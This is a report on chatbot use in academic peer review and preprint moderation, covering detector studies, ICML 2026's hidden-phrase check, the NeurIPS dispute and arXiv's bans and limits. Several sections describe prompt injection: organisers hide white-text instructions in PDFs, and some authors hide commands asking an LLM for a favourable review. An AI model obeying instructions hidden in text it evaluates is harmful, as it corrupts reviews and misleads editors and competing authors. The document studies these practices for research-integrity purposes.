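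Editors also want the invited expert's own opinion, which a chatbot can distort. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.25 points for papers with little LLM text and 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers. After controlling for paper quality, the study concluded that this difference arose because assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers and LLM-assisted papers are more common among weak papers, not because LLMs favour their own kind of prose. Reviews written entirely by LLMs gave such similar scores that they failed to separate good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who worked with an LLM were much less lenient than an LLM alone.

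Machine-written reviews can also be long without saying much. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, found that the AI reviews at ICLR 2026 were longer than the human ones, and says their criticisms were typically requests for a larger test set or for experiments much like those already in the paper. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's blog post, collects cases from the same conference. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space", probably because the chatbot could not read the figures. Another insisted that information was missing from a paper that contained it, and the authors withdrew their submission. Emi works for Pangram, and the cases in the blog post circulated because they were so bad, so this is weak evidence about the average AI review.

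LLMs can write better reviews than this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred these to the human reviews for technical accuracy and research suggestions. The system, which worked in several stages, found many more errors than a simple request for a review did. Poor quality therefore can't be the only objection to secretly machine-written reviews. The editor believes that a person has read the paper and formed a view of it, and the authors may get only the criticisms that a chatbot had already made of their draft.

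### How common it is

Estimates of AI use in reviews count different things, as they do for papers.

| Conferences | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and three conferences in 2023 | Review text that LLMs had substantially modified | 6.5–16.9% |
| ICLR 2025 | Reviews with an estimated LLM share above 15% | 26.7% |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated | 21% |
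| ICLR 2026 | Reviews in which Pangram found any AI involvement | Over half |

The oldest figures, which Saha and colleagues cite from earlier work, are now mainly of historical interest. They came from applying the mixture method to whole collections of reviews. Sharma and colleagues applied it to single reviews, which provide only a few hundred words of evidence each. The labels on individual reviews are therefore unreliable, but the near doubling in the share of reviews flagged within a year is harder to dismiss. Only 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers passed the same 15% threshold. AI text also became more common in reviews at *Organization Science*, so the trend isn't confined to computer science.

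The 21% figure, which Emi produced with Pangram's EditLens model, attracted the most attention. To check for false positives, Pangram also ran the model on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI.

Saha and colleagues object that the 21% probably includes mixed reviews, in which a person supplied the assessment and an LLM wrote it up, because Pangram labelled most such reviews "AI" in their tests. The 2022 control doesn't test for this, because reviewers didn't have ChatGPT then and the sample contains no mixed reviews. Reviews that an LLM only polished are a smaller problem, since Pangram's error rate of about 3% on them could explain only two or three of the 21 percentage points. The figure is best read as the share of reviews whose wording came mostly from an LLM, including some whose opinions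 came from the reviewer.

Not all of these reviews broke a rule that ICLR could enforce, because the conference allowed LLM use that reviewers disclosed and took responsibility for. In response to the outcry, ICLR said it would use detectors only for triage and rely on area chairs to identify the bad reviews.

### Hidden phrases chosen at random

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed a check that doesn't analyse the reviewer's style at all. It has four steps:

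1. The organisers compile a long list of phrases.
2. They draw one phrase at random for each review and keep a record of it.
3. They add an instruction to the PDF, for example in white text on the white page, that tells any LLM reading the file to put the phrase in its review.
4. When the review arrives, they search it for the phrase they drew.

The phrase that the hidden instruction tells a chatbot to include has to be unusual enough to identify but ordinary enough that a reviewer won't notice it. Rao and colleagues had most success with an invented citation at the start of the review, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". They combined 9,999 common surnames with 11 years to get 109,989 possible citations. When they hid the instruction in white text in ICLR papers and asked several chatbots of the time for reviews, an average of 98.6% of the reviews contained the right citation.

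Rao and colleagues measure safety by the family-wise error rate, the probability of flagging at least one honest review in the whole batch. Even a tiny false-positive rate per review can produce false accusations when a conference checks tens of thousands of reviews. In 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, they found about 320 citations from their list, an average of 0.032 per review. If the organisers had drawn a citation from the list at random for each review, the chance of even one match would have been at most 320/109,989, or about 0.3%. They found no false matches in these reviews or in 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024.

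A short list gives much less protection. Rao and colleagues also tried a list of 1,200 ordinary opening phrases, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". Human reviewers open with these often enough that the researchers had to exclude many reviews and some phrases from the test to keep the family-wise error rate below 1%. The test then caught only 6 of the 100 LLM-written reviews mixed in with the ones from 2021, compared with all 100 at the same error rate when they used invented citations.

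### Why a false match is so unlikely

ICML 2026 used a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. A review matched only if it contained both. The number of possible pairs is

C(170,000, 2) = (170,000 × 169,999) / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

Suppose an honest review happens to contain k phrases from the dictionary. These form C(k, 2) = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the review matches only if the organisers drew one of those pairs. So

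chance of a false match = C(k, 2) / C(170,000, 2)

A review with fewer than two dictionary phrases can't match. For the whole conference, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for all the reviews. This limit holds even if the reviews aren't independent, as may happen when several reviewers have the same paper. The last column applies it to the roughly 53,000 reviews that ICML checked for enforcement.

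| Dictionary phrases in each review | Pairs | Chance that one review matches | Chance of any false alarm in 53,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 14.4 billion | 1 in 273,000 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 in 516 million | 1 in 9,700 |
| 20 | 190 | 1 in 76 million | 1 in 1,400 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 220 |

ICML reported a chance of 1 in 10,000 but did not say how many dictionary phrases the reviews contained. The row for eight phrases gives almost the same result, so the published figure is consistent with an average of about eight per review. This is an estimate from the published numbers, and the typical review could contain fewer, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of phrases and a few long reviews would dominate the total.

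A reviewer whose normal prose is full of dictionary phrases has a higher risk of a false match, but even with 50 phrases the risk is only one in 12 million. This low risk for every reviewer is the check's main advantage over a text detector, whose errors can cluster in one person's reviews. If the check catches 80% of pasted reviews and the average review contains eight phrases, a match multiplies the odds of a breach by about 400 million. Even if only one reviewer in 10,000 broke the rule, practically every match would be correct.

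The calculation covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer might also notice the instruction and mention the two phrases as a warning, so a person at ICML read every match before the conference acted on it. A match shows that an LLM read the file and that some of its output reached the review, but not how much of the review the LLM wrote.

### Enforcement at ICML 2026

ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025, then replaced the ban with two policies for its main track in 2026. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy allowed them to use an LLM to understand the paper, explore related work and polish their reviews, provided that its operator didn't train on the data and limited how long it kept them. They could not delegate any part of the assessment to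 it, including the questions for the authors. In ICML's published examples, reviewers could ask an LLM clarifying questions about the paper but could not ask for a summary.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy or accept either, and reviewers stated a preference. Half of the reviewers who answered were happy with either policy, which let the organisers match them to papers. About 63% of reviewers were assigned the conservative policy, and ICML says they had all chosen it or said they would accept it. Kim and colleagues also count 486 reviewers recruited late by area chairs who had to follow the conservative policy, apparently without a choice. The reviewing website showed every reviewer their policy and repeated it on each assigned paper, but in the survey, about two months after the review period, 124 of 1,281 reviewers weren't sure which policy they had worked under.

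ICML planted its two phrases in the PDFs, found both in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the conservative policy, and deleted those reviews. For 51 of the reviewers, more than half of their reviews matched, so ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Some reviewers wrote to accept responsibility, which is modest independent evidence that the matches were correct. ICML said it was judging neither the quality of the reviews nor the reviewers' intentions.

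ICML requires some authors to act as reciprocal reviewers, reviewing other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers with papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected 497 papers because of them, about 2% of all submissions. An early version of ICML's announcement attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, an error the organisers corrected on 26 March.

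The organisers concede that reviewers can easily get around the check, and that it may catch only those who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

### Three measures of the same conference

The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those under the conservative policy at ICML 2026. Kim and colleagues also measured LLM use there with their survey and with Pangram, and got much higher figures. In the survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under that policy (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Pangram classed only 52.2% of a sample of reviews on conservative-policy papers as human-written.

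| Measure | What it counts | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hidden phrases | Reviews containing LLM output based on the planted file | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admit to something their policy forbade | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews that it did not class as human-written | 47.8% | 63.0% |

The hidden phrases can only catch reviewers who have a chatbot write or edit review text in a chat that includes the paper. They miss reviewers who ask a chatbot to explain an equation, or to polish a paragraph in a chat without the paper. These are common uses. Of the surveyed reviewers who had used an LLM, 74% had it polish their text and 67% used it to understand the paper. Under the permissive policy, a match didn't prove a breach, because reviewers were allowed to upload the paper and then polish their review in the same chat, and ICML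 took no action on those matches.

The survey measured the share of reviewers who used an LLM, not the share of reviews. The hidden phrases caught 506 reviewers, about 4.5% of those under the conservative policy. That is three times the share of reviews caught, because most of these reviewers had only one or two matching reviews. The survey also excluded everyone ICML had caught. If respondents were typical, including those reviewers would raise the survey's 22.5% to about 26%. On that assumption, the hidden phrases caught about one in six of the conservative-policy reviewers who used an LLM, or fewer if some respondents didn't admit it.

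The respondents may not have been typical. Only about 7% of reviewers took part, and 41% of these had received ICML's highest award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for the awards hardly changed the result (23.3%), but it can't account for any reluctance to answer questions about breaking rules.

Pangram classifies reviews by their wording alone, so it can't detect that a reviewer had a chatbot explain the paper. Its 47.8% figure also includes reviews labelled "Mixed", some of which may comply with the conservative policy, which exempted grammar checkers. But in Saha and colleagues' small test, Grammarly's edits led to too few "Mixed" labels to explain the figure. Either many reviewers broke the policy without admitting it, or Pangram flags permitted editing more often than the tests suggest. Kim and colleagues call the classifications imperfect estimates but interpret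 them as a sign of substantial noncompliance.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the choice of policy affects what happens to papers. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy and moved a random tenth to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one of the two policies and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher in one of the two comparisons, perhaps partly because longer reviews look better.

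An author deciding whether to insist on the conservative policy can take some comfort from this, since it seems to change the chance of acceptance by no more than two or three percentage points. But the trial doesn't show that LLMs have no influence on reviews. It compared policies, and reviewers under both of them used LLMs. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one. If LLM use changes a reviewer's score by d points, a gap of 13 percentage points in use would change the average by only 0.13d. The margin of error on the average was about 0.07 points, so the trial could have missed an effect of half a point on each review that involved an LLM. (This assumes that the policy affects scores only through the kind of use that Pangram detects.)

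The 13-point gap is still the best evidence that a ban changes behaviour. Kim and colleagues assigned the policy by lottery, so Pangram's mistakes should have affected both groups about equally. The ban reduced LLM use but did not come close to ending it.

### The dispute over NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS also put hidden instructions into the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, and several reviewers found them and complained, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents for reviewing, which made the instructions visible. Auer assumed the paper's authors had added them and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in another paper and a Reddit thread about them. Other reviewers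 may have penalised authors for the organisers' text without learning of the mistake.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers Atito was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of Atito's own submission. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it was writing to ask every reviewer who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers, but this protects authors only if the reviewer contacts the conference.

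Auer also objects more broadly that planting traps amounts to "treating your reviewers as suspects" and damages a system that depends on goodwill. Atito thinks the method doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped develop the method and served as ICML's scientific integrity chair, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from chatbots. Shah is not a neutral source, but several survey respondents praised ICML's check without being asked about it, which gives the claim some backing.

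NeurIPS said it couldn't discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. This is a good reason to keep the phrases secret, but a weaker reason not to tell reviewers that the instructions exist. ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period, and the conference still caught 506 people. If NeurIPS had announced the instructions at the start, it would have spared authors from suspicion without making detection much less effective.

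The Transmitter's examples of the phrases include "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write. Ordinary phrases can still work if the organisers draw several at random from a long list. But if all of Atito's papers contained the same phrases, and not just the same wording of the instruction, there was no random draw and ICML's calculation doesn't apply. A reviewer whom NeurIPS accused on this basis could reasonably ask how many phrases were on the list and how the organisers chose them.

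### Authors who ask for praise

Auer's suspicion was reasonable. Since 2025, conferences and journals have had to deal with manuscripts in which authors hid instructions for an LLM to write a favourable review. Philosophy News shows one from the LaTeX source of a paper on arXiv, where the formatting commands make the text white and almost microscopic. These instructions exploit the same weakness as the organisers' test, which is that an LLM can't reliably tell the text it should evaluate from a command it should obey.

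Some authors describe this as self-defence. Philosophy News interviewed one whose paper was rejected after a review that seemed to be written entirely by an LLM. The other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance, the suspect reviewer never answered follow-up questions, and the editors did not find a replacement. Nair, writing for Enago, says authors call the practice names such as "counter-attack", "stress test" and "honeypot", and argues that a reviewer's violation doesn't justify the author's.

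ICML's ethics statement, which Nair quotes, compares a hidden request for praise to a bribe, which is misconduct to offer even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. If the request works, the paper may take a place that another author's paper would have had, so the harm isn't limited to reviewers who are already cheating, as one defence of the practice claims. Nair adds that hidden instructions could also influence the AI tools some publishers now use to sort submissions, so banning reviewers from using LLMs wouldn't remove the danger.

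An author who hides a request for a telltale phrase in a paper, rather than a request for praise, is doing something closer to what ICML did. But the author has an interest in discrediting a negative review, and the editor has no independent record of which phrase the author chose or when. An author who suspects that a review is machine-written is better off sending the editor the passages that don't fit the paper.

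An editor who learns of hidden text should first compare the file the authors uploaded with the one sent to reviewers, to see whether the text came from the authors or was added later. Extracting all the text from the PDF, or opening the LaTeX source, reveals most instructions of this kind. Much hidden text is harmless, such as the searchable layer that scanned pages often have, or the descriptions that figures can have for blind readers. A command to recommend acceptance has no such explanation, so it is stronger evidence of intent than any text detector's result. It doesn't show which author added it, so the editor should write to all of them.

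## Penalties, and rules that do not depend on a detector

After the authors reply or fail to reply, the editor must choose among a few responses. These differ mainly in how much harm they do if the editor is wrong.

### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | What the editor should be able to show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Nothing. It suits cases where permitted editing could explain the evidence | A breach goes unpunished |
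| Rejection | Ordinary weaknesses in the paper, or a breach that the authors have had a chance to explain | The authors lose months but can submit elsewhere |
| Correction | A specific error or a missing declaration, in a paper whose findings still hold | A notice on a sound paper |
| Retraction | Findings that readers can't rely on, or a serious breach | A lasting public mark against every author |
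| Ban | Who was responsible, as well as what happened | The server or journal shuts out honest work unrelated to the case |

A detector score alone does not justify any of the last three, but it can justify a letter to the author. If the reply does not settle who wrote the paper, the editor can still reject it for a weak argument or missing data. The rejection letter should give those reasons and leave out the suspicion, which the author would have no way to answer.

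The same trace of chatbot use can lead to different outcomes. *Toxins* only corrected a paper that contained a leftover ChatGPT label, while *PLOS ONE* retracted one in which the label had led the editors to apparently nonexistent references. For a single false reference, a correction is enough if the authors can name a real work that supports the sentence. If they can't, the claim must also be removed, and a paper that depends on it may have to be retracted.

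COPE lists undisclosed AI involvement among the grounds for retraction, but retracting sound studies over undeclared language edits would punish readers as well as authors. Adding the missing declaration usually corrects that breach. When the evidence remains inconclusive, COPE also allows a journal to publish an expression of concern, which warns readers without declaring the paper invalid. The most common outcome is no action, as with 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit.

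### arXiv's one-year ban

Bans are rarer. The best-known is arXiv's, which Thomas Dietterich, then chair of its computer science section, announced on X on 14 May 2026. The ban lasts one year, after which arXiv requires the author's submissions to be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue first. It applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what an LLM produced. According to 404 Media, Dietterich's examples were hallucinated references and comments from the LLM to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers.

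arXiv can ban an author for a single offence, but a section chair must first confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal (The Next Web, 2026). arXiv allows authors to use AI and requires them to report significant use. The offence is therefore carelessness, and an author who declared using a chatbot can still commit it.

Some coverage made the rule sound broader than it is. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) described a ban for LLM-written submissions with plagiarism, bias, errors or misleading content. The posts quoted in Research Information list those problems as things authors are responsible for. The ban itself requires proof that authors didn't check the LLM's output, so an ordinary mistake in a paper that an LLM helped to write should not trigger it.

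In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave a somewhat milder account to CERN Courier (2026). He said suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. arXiv will then require peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", and it typically lifts that restriction after three such papers. He also described the rule as consistent enforcement of existing standards.

arXiv does use software to find suspects. CERN Courier reports that a detection algorithm picks out papers, and that readers can file complaints about those it misses. The algorithm affects only which papers a person examines, which is a much safer use than letting a score decide. It could still be unfair in a less obvious way. If it responds to chatbot-like prose, arXiv will check the references of people who polish their English more often, and so catch their slips more often than those of other authors.

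**The case for the ban** rests on deterrence. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that there are many rules "but not so many enforcement mechanisms", and saw the ban as aimed mainly at paper mills. Sigurðsson, quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, said the public doesn't see the worst submissions because arXiv rejects them, and that extra consequences stop the same people from trying repeatedly. Without a penalty, a mill loses nothing by deleting the chatbot's comments from a rejected paper and resubmitting it.

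Unlike a detector score, the evidence is also something an accused author can check.

Vitomir Kovanovic's main objection in ScienceAlert (2026) is to **punishing co-authors**. Kovanovic, of Adelaide University, argues that in a team of dozens each member trusts the others' sections, so banning all of them for one person's invented reference seems harsh. arXiv generally holds all authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, Sigurðsson said, arXiv would let the collaboration identify and sanction the person who posted without clearance, though arXiv might suspend that person as well. arXiv has also seen outsiders add a collaboration's name without telling the collaboration. Teams of five or fifty are too small for this exception and often too large for everyone to check every reference.

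Kovanovic also points out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for discredited theories or illogical arguments. The difference is defensible, since moderators can prove that a reference doesn't exist far more easily than they can prove that an argument is bad. But it means the penalty depends on what is easy to prove, and a paper with one invented reference may do less damage than one with invented data.

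Honest mistakes are harder to penalize fairly. Dietterich argues that if authors didn't check the LLM's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That conclusion is nearly justified when a paper still contains a chatbot's request for real data, but not when it has one garbled reference among 60 good ones, which shows only that nobody checked that entry. Most affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two fabricated references. An author may also have copied a false reference from someone else's paper without using an LLM. A graduated penalty would fit the evidence better. arXiv could return a paper with one bad reference for correction, and keep the ban for repeated cases, several fabrications or leftover instructions about missing data.

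Kovanovic proposes something similar, in which AI systems would check every reference list and people would review the flags. The free checkers described earlier wrongly flagged 28% to 75% of sound references. That error rate is intolerable if a flag leads to a ban, but much less serious if the author only has to confirm a few citations before the paper is posted. The drawback is that a paper mill would get its errors corrected for free.

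Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, worries about uneven enforcement. Richardson told Times Higher Education that arXiv would have to judge thousands of cases a year and answer the appeals. GPTZero found fabricated references in about 1% of accepted NeurIPS papers. At that rate, arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September would have included roughly 400 cases, which supports Richardson's estimate. Pursuing only a few would save work, but careless authors would have little to fear, and those who were caught could fairly object to being singled out.

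arXiv doesn't appear to have published the number of bans since May. Sigurðsson said in July that rejections had risen and that the number of submissions held for review had risen faster, but neither figure shows how many people lost their access. Without a count, outsiders can't judge whether the rule deters anyone or whom it falls on. A yearly table of cases, bans and successful appeals would answer most of this without naming a single author.

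### Limits that ignore who wrote the text

Other rules can be enforced without proof of chatbot use because they apply to everyone. arXiv has introduced three such rules since October 2025.

**Review and position papers.** *Attention Authors* (2025) requires review articles and position papers to be accepted through peer review at a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv's computer science category. According to 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. The Decoder reported that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. A chatbot can produce one without any new results.

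The rule moves the work of judging these papers to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers. It also makes a false alarm elsewhere more harmful. If NeurIPS wrongly rejects a position paper because of a detector score, its author can't post it in arXiv's computer science category either until another venue accepts it. Authors at rich institutions have alternatives. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, advertised itself to Stanford's computer scientists as a place to post such papers and get a DOI immediately. An author without a university has fewer places to post, and probably fewer readers there.

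**Endorsement.** Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed the backing of an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, an academic email address was enough. The change makes throwaway accounts harder to use, but endorsement depends on whom the author knows rather than on what the paper contains. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says that after they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". This is only the researcher's account, but the rule probably does burden people outside universities.

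Despite arXiv's endorsement rule, Contaldi counted 13,536 distinct authors of mathematics papers in September 2026, up from 8,267 a year before. These figures can't show that the rule failed, because many of these people may have posted on arXiv in earlier years, and growth might have been even faster without endorsement.

**Two submissions a month.** Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active at once. Rejected papers count towards the two. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), calls this a "stopgap" and notes that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators could deal individually with the few people who exceeded it. Contaldi's paper, by contrast, took about 3.75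 hours from the first question to a complete draft, including data retrieval. Contaldi estimates that a comparable analysis would normally take at least a working week.

In the early data, the limit has not reversed the rise in submissions. By 23 October arXiv had received 31,672 submissions, 14% more than in the whole of October 2025. The month's total was about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), some 4% above September's record with the same number of weekdays. Nobody knows how many submissions arXiv would have received in October without the limit.

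Contaldi had predicted this. The limit can displace a paper only if at least one of its authors has three or more papers that month, which was true of 23.5% of mathematics papers in September. That figure is a generous upper bound, because the limit applies only to the author who submits. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different members submit. Two thirds of the growth in mathematics papers came from more people writing them, most of whom never reach the limit.

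This seems to contradict Dietterich, who told Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a relatively small proportion of authors were using up a disproportionate share of moderators' time and delaying good papers by days or weeks. Both can be right, because Contaldi's data cover papers that arXiv posted, while the worst repeat submitters may be sending papers that it rejects. The limit could then spare the moderators a lot of work without changing the public totals. The numbers of rejected submissions and support tickets in October would show whether it did, but arXiv doesn't seem to have released them.

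The limit of two submissions a month mostly burdens people who work alone. A mathematician with five papers, each with a different co-author, can have all five posted in October. Someone with five solo papers has to spread them over three months, and a mistaken rejection uses up one of that month's two submissions. But the limit still allows 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers write, so most honest authors will face only an occasional delay.

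In a post that Avasthi (2026) acknowledges drafting with Claude, Avasthi objects to the principle of arXiv's limit because it sizes the scientific record by "human bandwidth instead of by how much science is being done". Avasthi argues that people still choose the questions and judge the results, whatever tools they use. This is a strong argument against a permanent limit but a weaker one against a temporary one, since a paper that waits weeks for a moderator is also held up by human bandwidth.

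From November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away papers about AI models and the future of AI for about three months while it wrote a policy. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. Its director, Cohen (2026), announced the resulting policy in March. The pause did not require anyone to judge whether AI had written a paper, but it excluded people who study AI as well as those who used AI to do their research.

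Several computer science conferences have also capped submissions, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in October. A fee per paper would limit submissions too, but paper mills can pass it on to their customers, so a fee high enough to deter them would first shut out doctoral students in poor countries.

Reciprocal reviewing requires authors to contribute labour instead of money. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025), from the shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences, requires all authors to register as reviewers or area chairs. The system automatically desk-rejects papers whose authors haven't registered. Reviewers who don't deliver on time lose access to the reviews of their own papers, and the organisers may bar them from the next round. Unlike bans and detectors, this adds reviewers as submissions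 grow. But it also recruits people who don't want to review, and reviewers at ICML often blamed workload for their doubtful uses of an LLM. A venue that requires its authors to review should expect more reviews pasted from chatbots and check for them.

### Four positions on enforcement

Editors, conference chairs and critics disagree about how much of this is worth doing. Their views fall roughly into four positions, which a venue can combine.

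The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track came closest to banning AI text and enforcing the ban with a detector. They forbade AI use beyond copy-editing and rejected papers based on Pangram's scores. Their best argument is that authors, not volunteer reviewers, should bear the burden of machine text. The best detectors' low error rates on unedited prose support their policy, as does ICML's lottery, in which the ban reduced LLM use.

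The strongest evidence against penalties based on detectors comes from Saha and colleagues, who tested Pangram on AI-polished reviews. It missed three quarters of these reviews, which would be violations under a total ban. It labelled 3% "AI", which would be false accusations if the rule allowed polishing. Long documents and high thresholds reduce the false accusations but not the missed violations.

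One policy is to act only on hard evidence, such as a nonexistent reference or a planted phrase. arXiv follows it when it imposes a ban, and ICML followed it when it searched for its hidden phrases. Editors with such evidence don't have to estimate a base rate or explain a detector's percentage, and honest authors who write unusual prose are safe. If penalties are severe, this is the only policy that protects people adequately.

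A rule that punishes only visible carelessness misses many violations. Judging by the anonymous survey, ICML's phrases caught at most about one in six of the reviewers who used an LLM against the rules. Hard evidence may also be becoming rarer. Chatbots that search the web invent fewer references, and on 28 November a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that quality-control tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users adapt. Such a rule will therefore catch fewer people each year, even if no author becomes more careful.

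**Journals should require disclosure and remove its stigma.** ICMJE and Oxford University Press want authors to say how they used AI, and Oxford presented its guidelines as a way to help them do so with confidence. If declaring chatbot use did authors no harm, honest authors would have no reason to hide it, second-language writers could get help openly, and editors could ask about the part of the work that matters. Of the four measures, this is the cheapest to run and the least likely to hurt anyone.

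He and Bu's count of 76 disclosures in 75,172 papers is evidence against this policy. Supporters can fairly reply that those authors were writing under the stigma that the policy is meant to remove, but no journal seems to have tested whether removing it works. A journal could do so by promising in its instructions that reviewers won't see declarations of language editing, then comparing the declaration rate before and after. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library doubts that transparency can be enough while universities count publications, because it expects many researchers to go on using AI unwisely or without saying so.

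Avasthi argues for judging a paper by its content, whatever its origin. Kovanovic comes near this position in writing that most researchers would not regard AI-generated text as a problem in itself. A false claim misleads readers equally whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a true one is equally useful. This approach needs no detector, only the existing rule that authors are responsible for what they submit. It also treats a translated paper the same as a native speaker's.

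Judging a paper by its content used to be easier. The *Science* study by Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex language is no longer a reliable sign of merit, according to Gizmodo's *Despair inducing analysis shows AI eroding the reliability of science publishing*. The dispute over that study concerns authors' output, not this finding. Editors and moderators who once dismissed a careless paper after a page now have to read far enough to find out whether polished prose has any substance, and arXiv's moderators have twice as many papers to read as two years ago.

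Wonkhe's *Detection tools won’t save the scholarly record from the AI paper avalanche* proposes reducing the number of papers by having universities reward rigorous individual papers over rapid, incremental ones in recruitment and promotion. That would help whichever position a journal takes, but no editor can bring it about alone. In the meantime, judging content properly requires more reviewers or fewer papers per reviewer. This is the best argument for reciprocal reviewing and submission caps, and arXiv says its limit is partly meant to give it time to improve its moderation.
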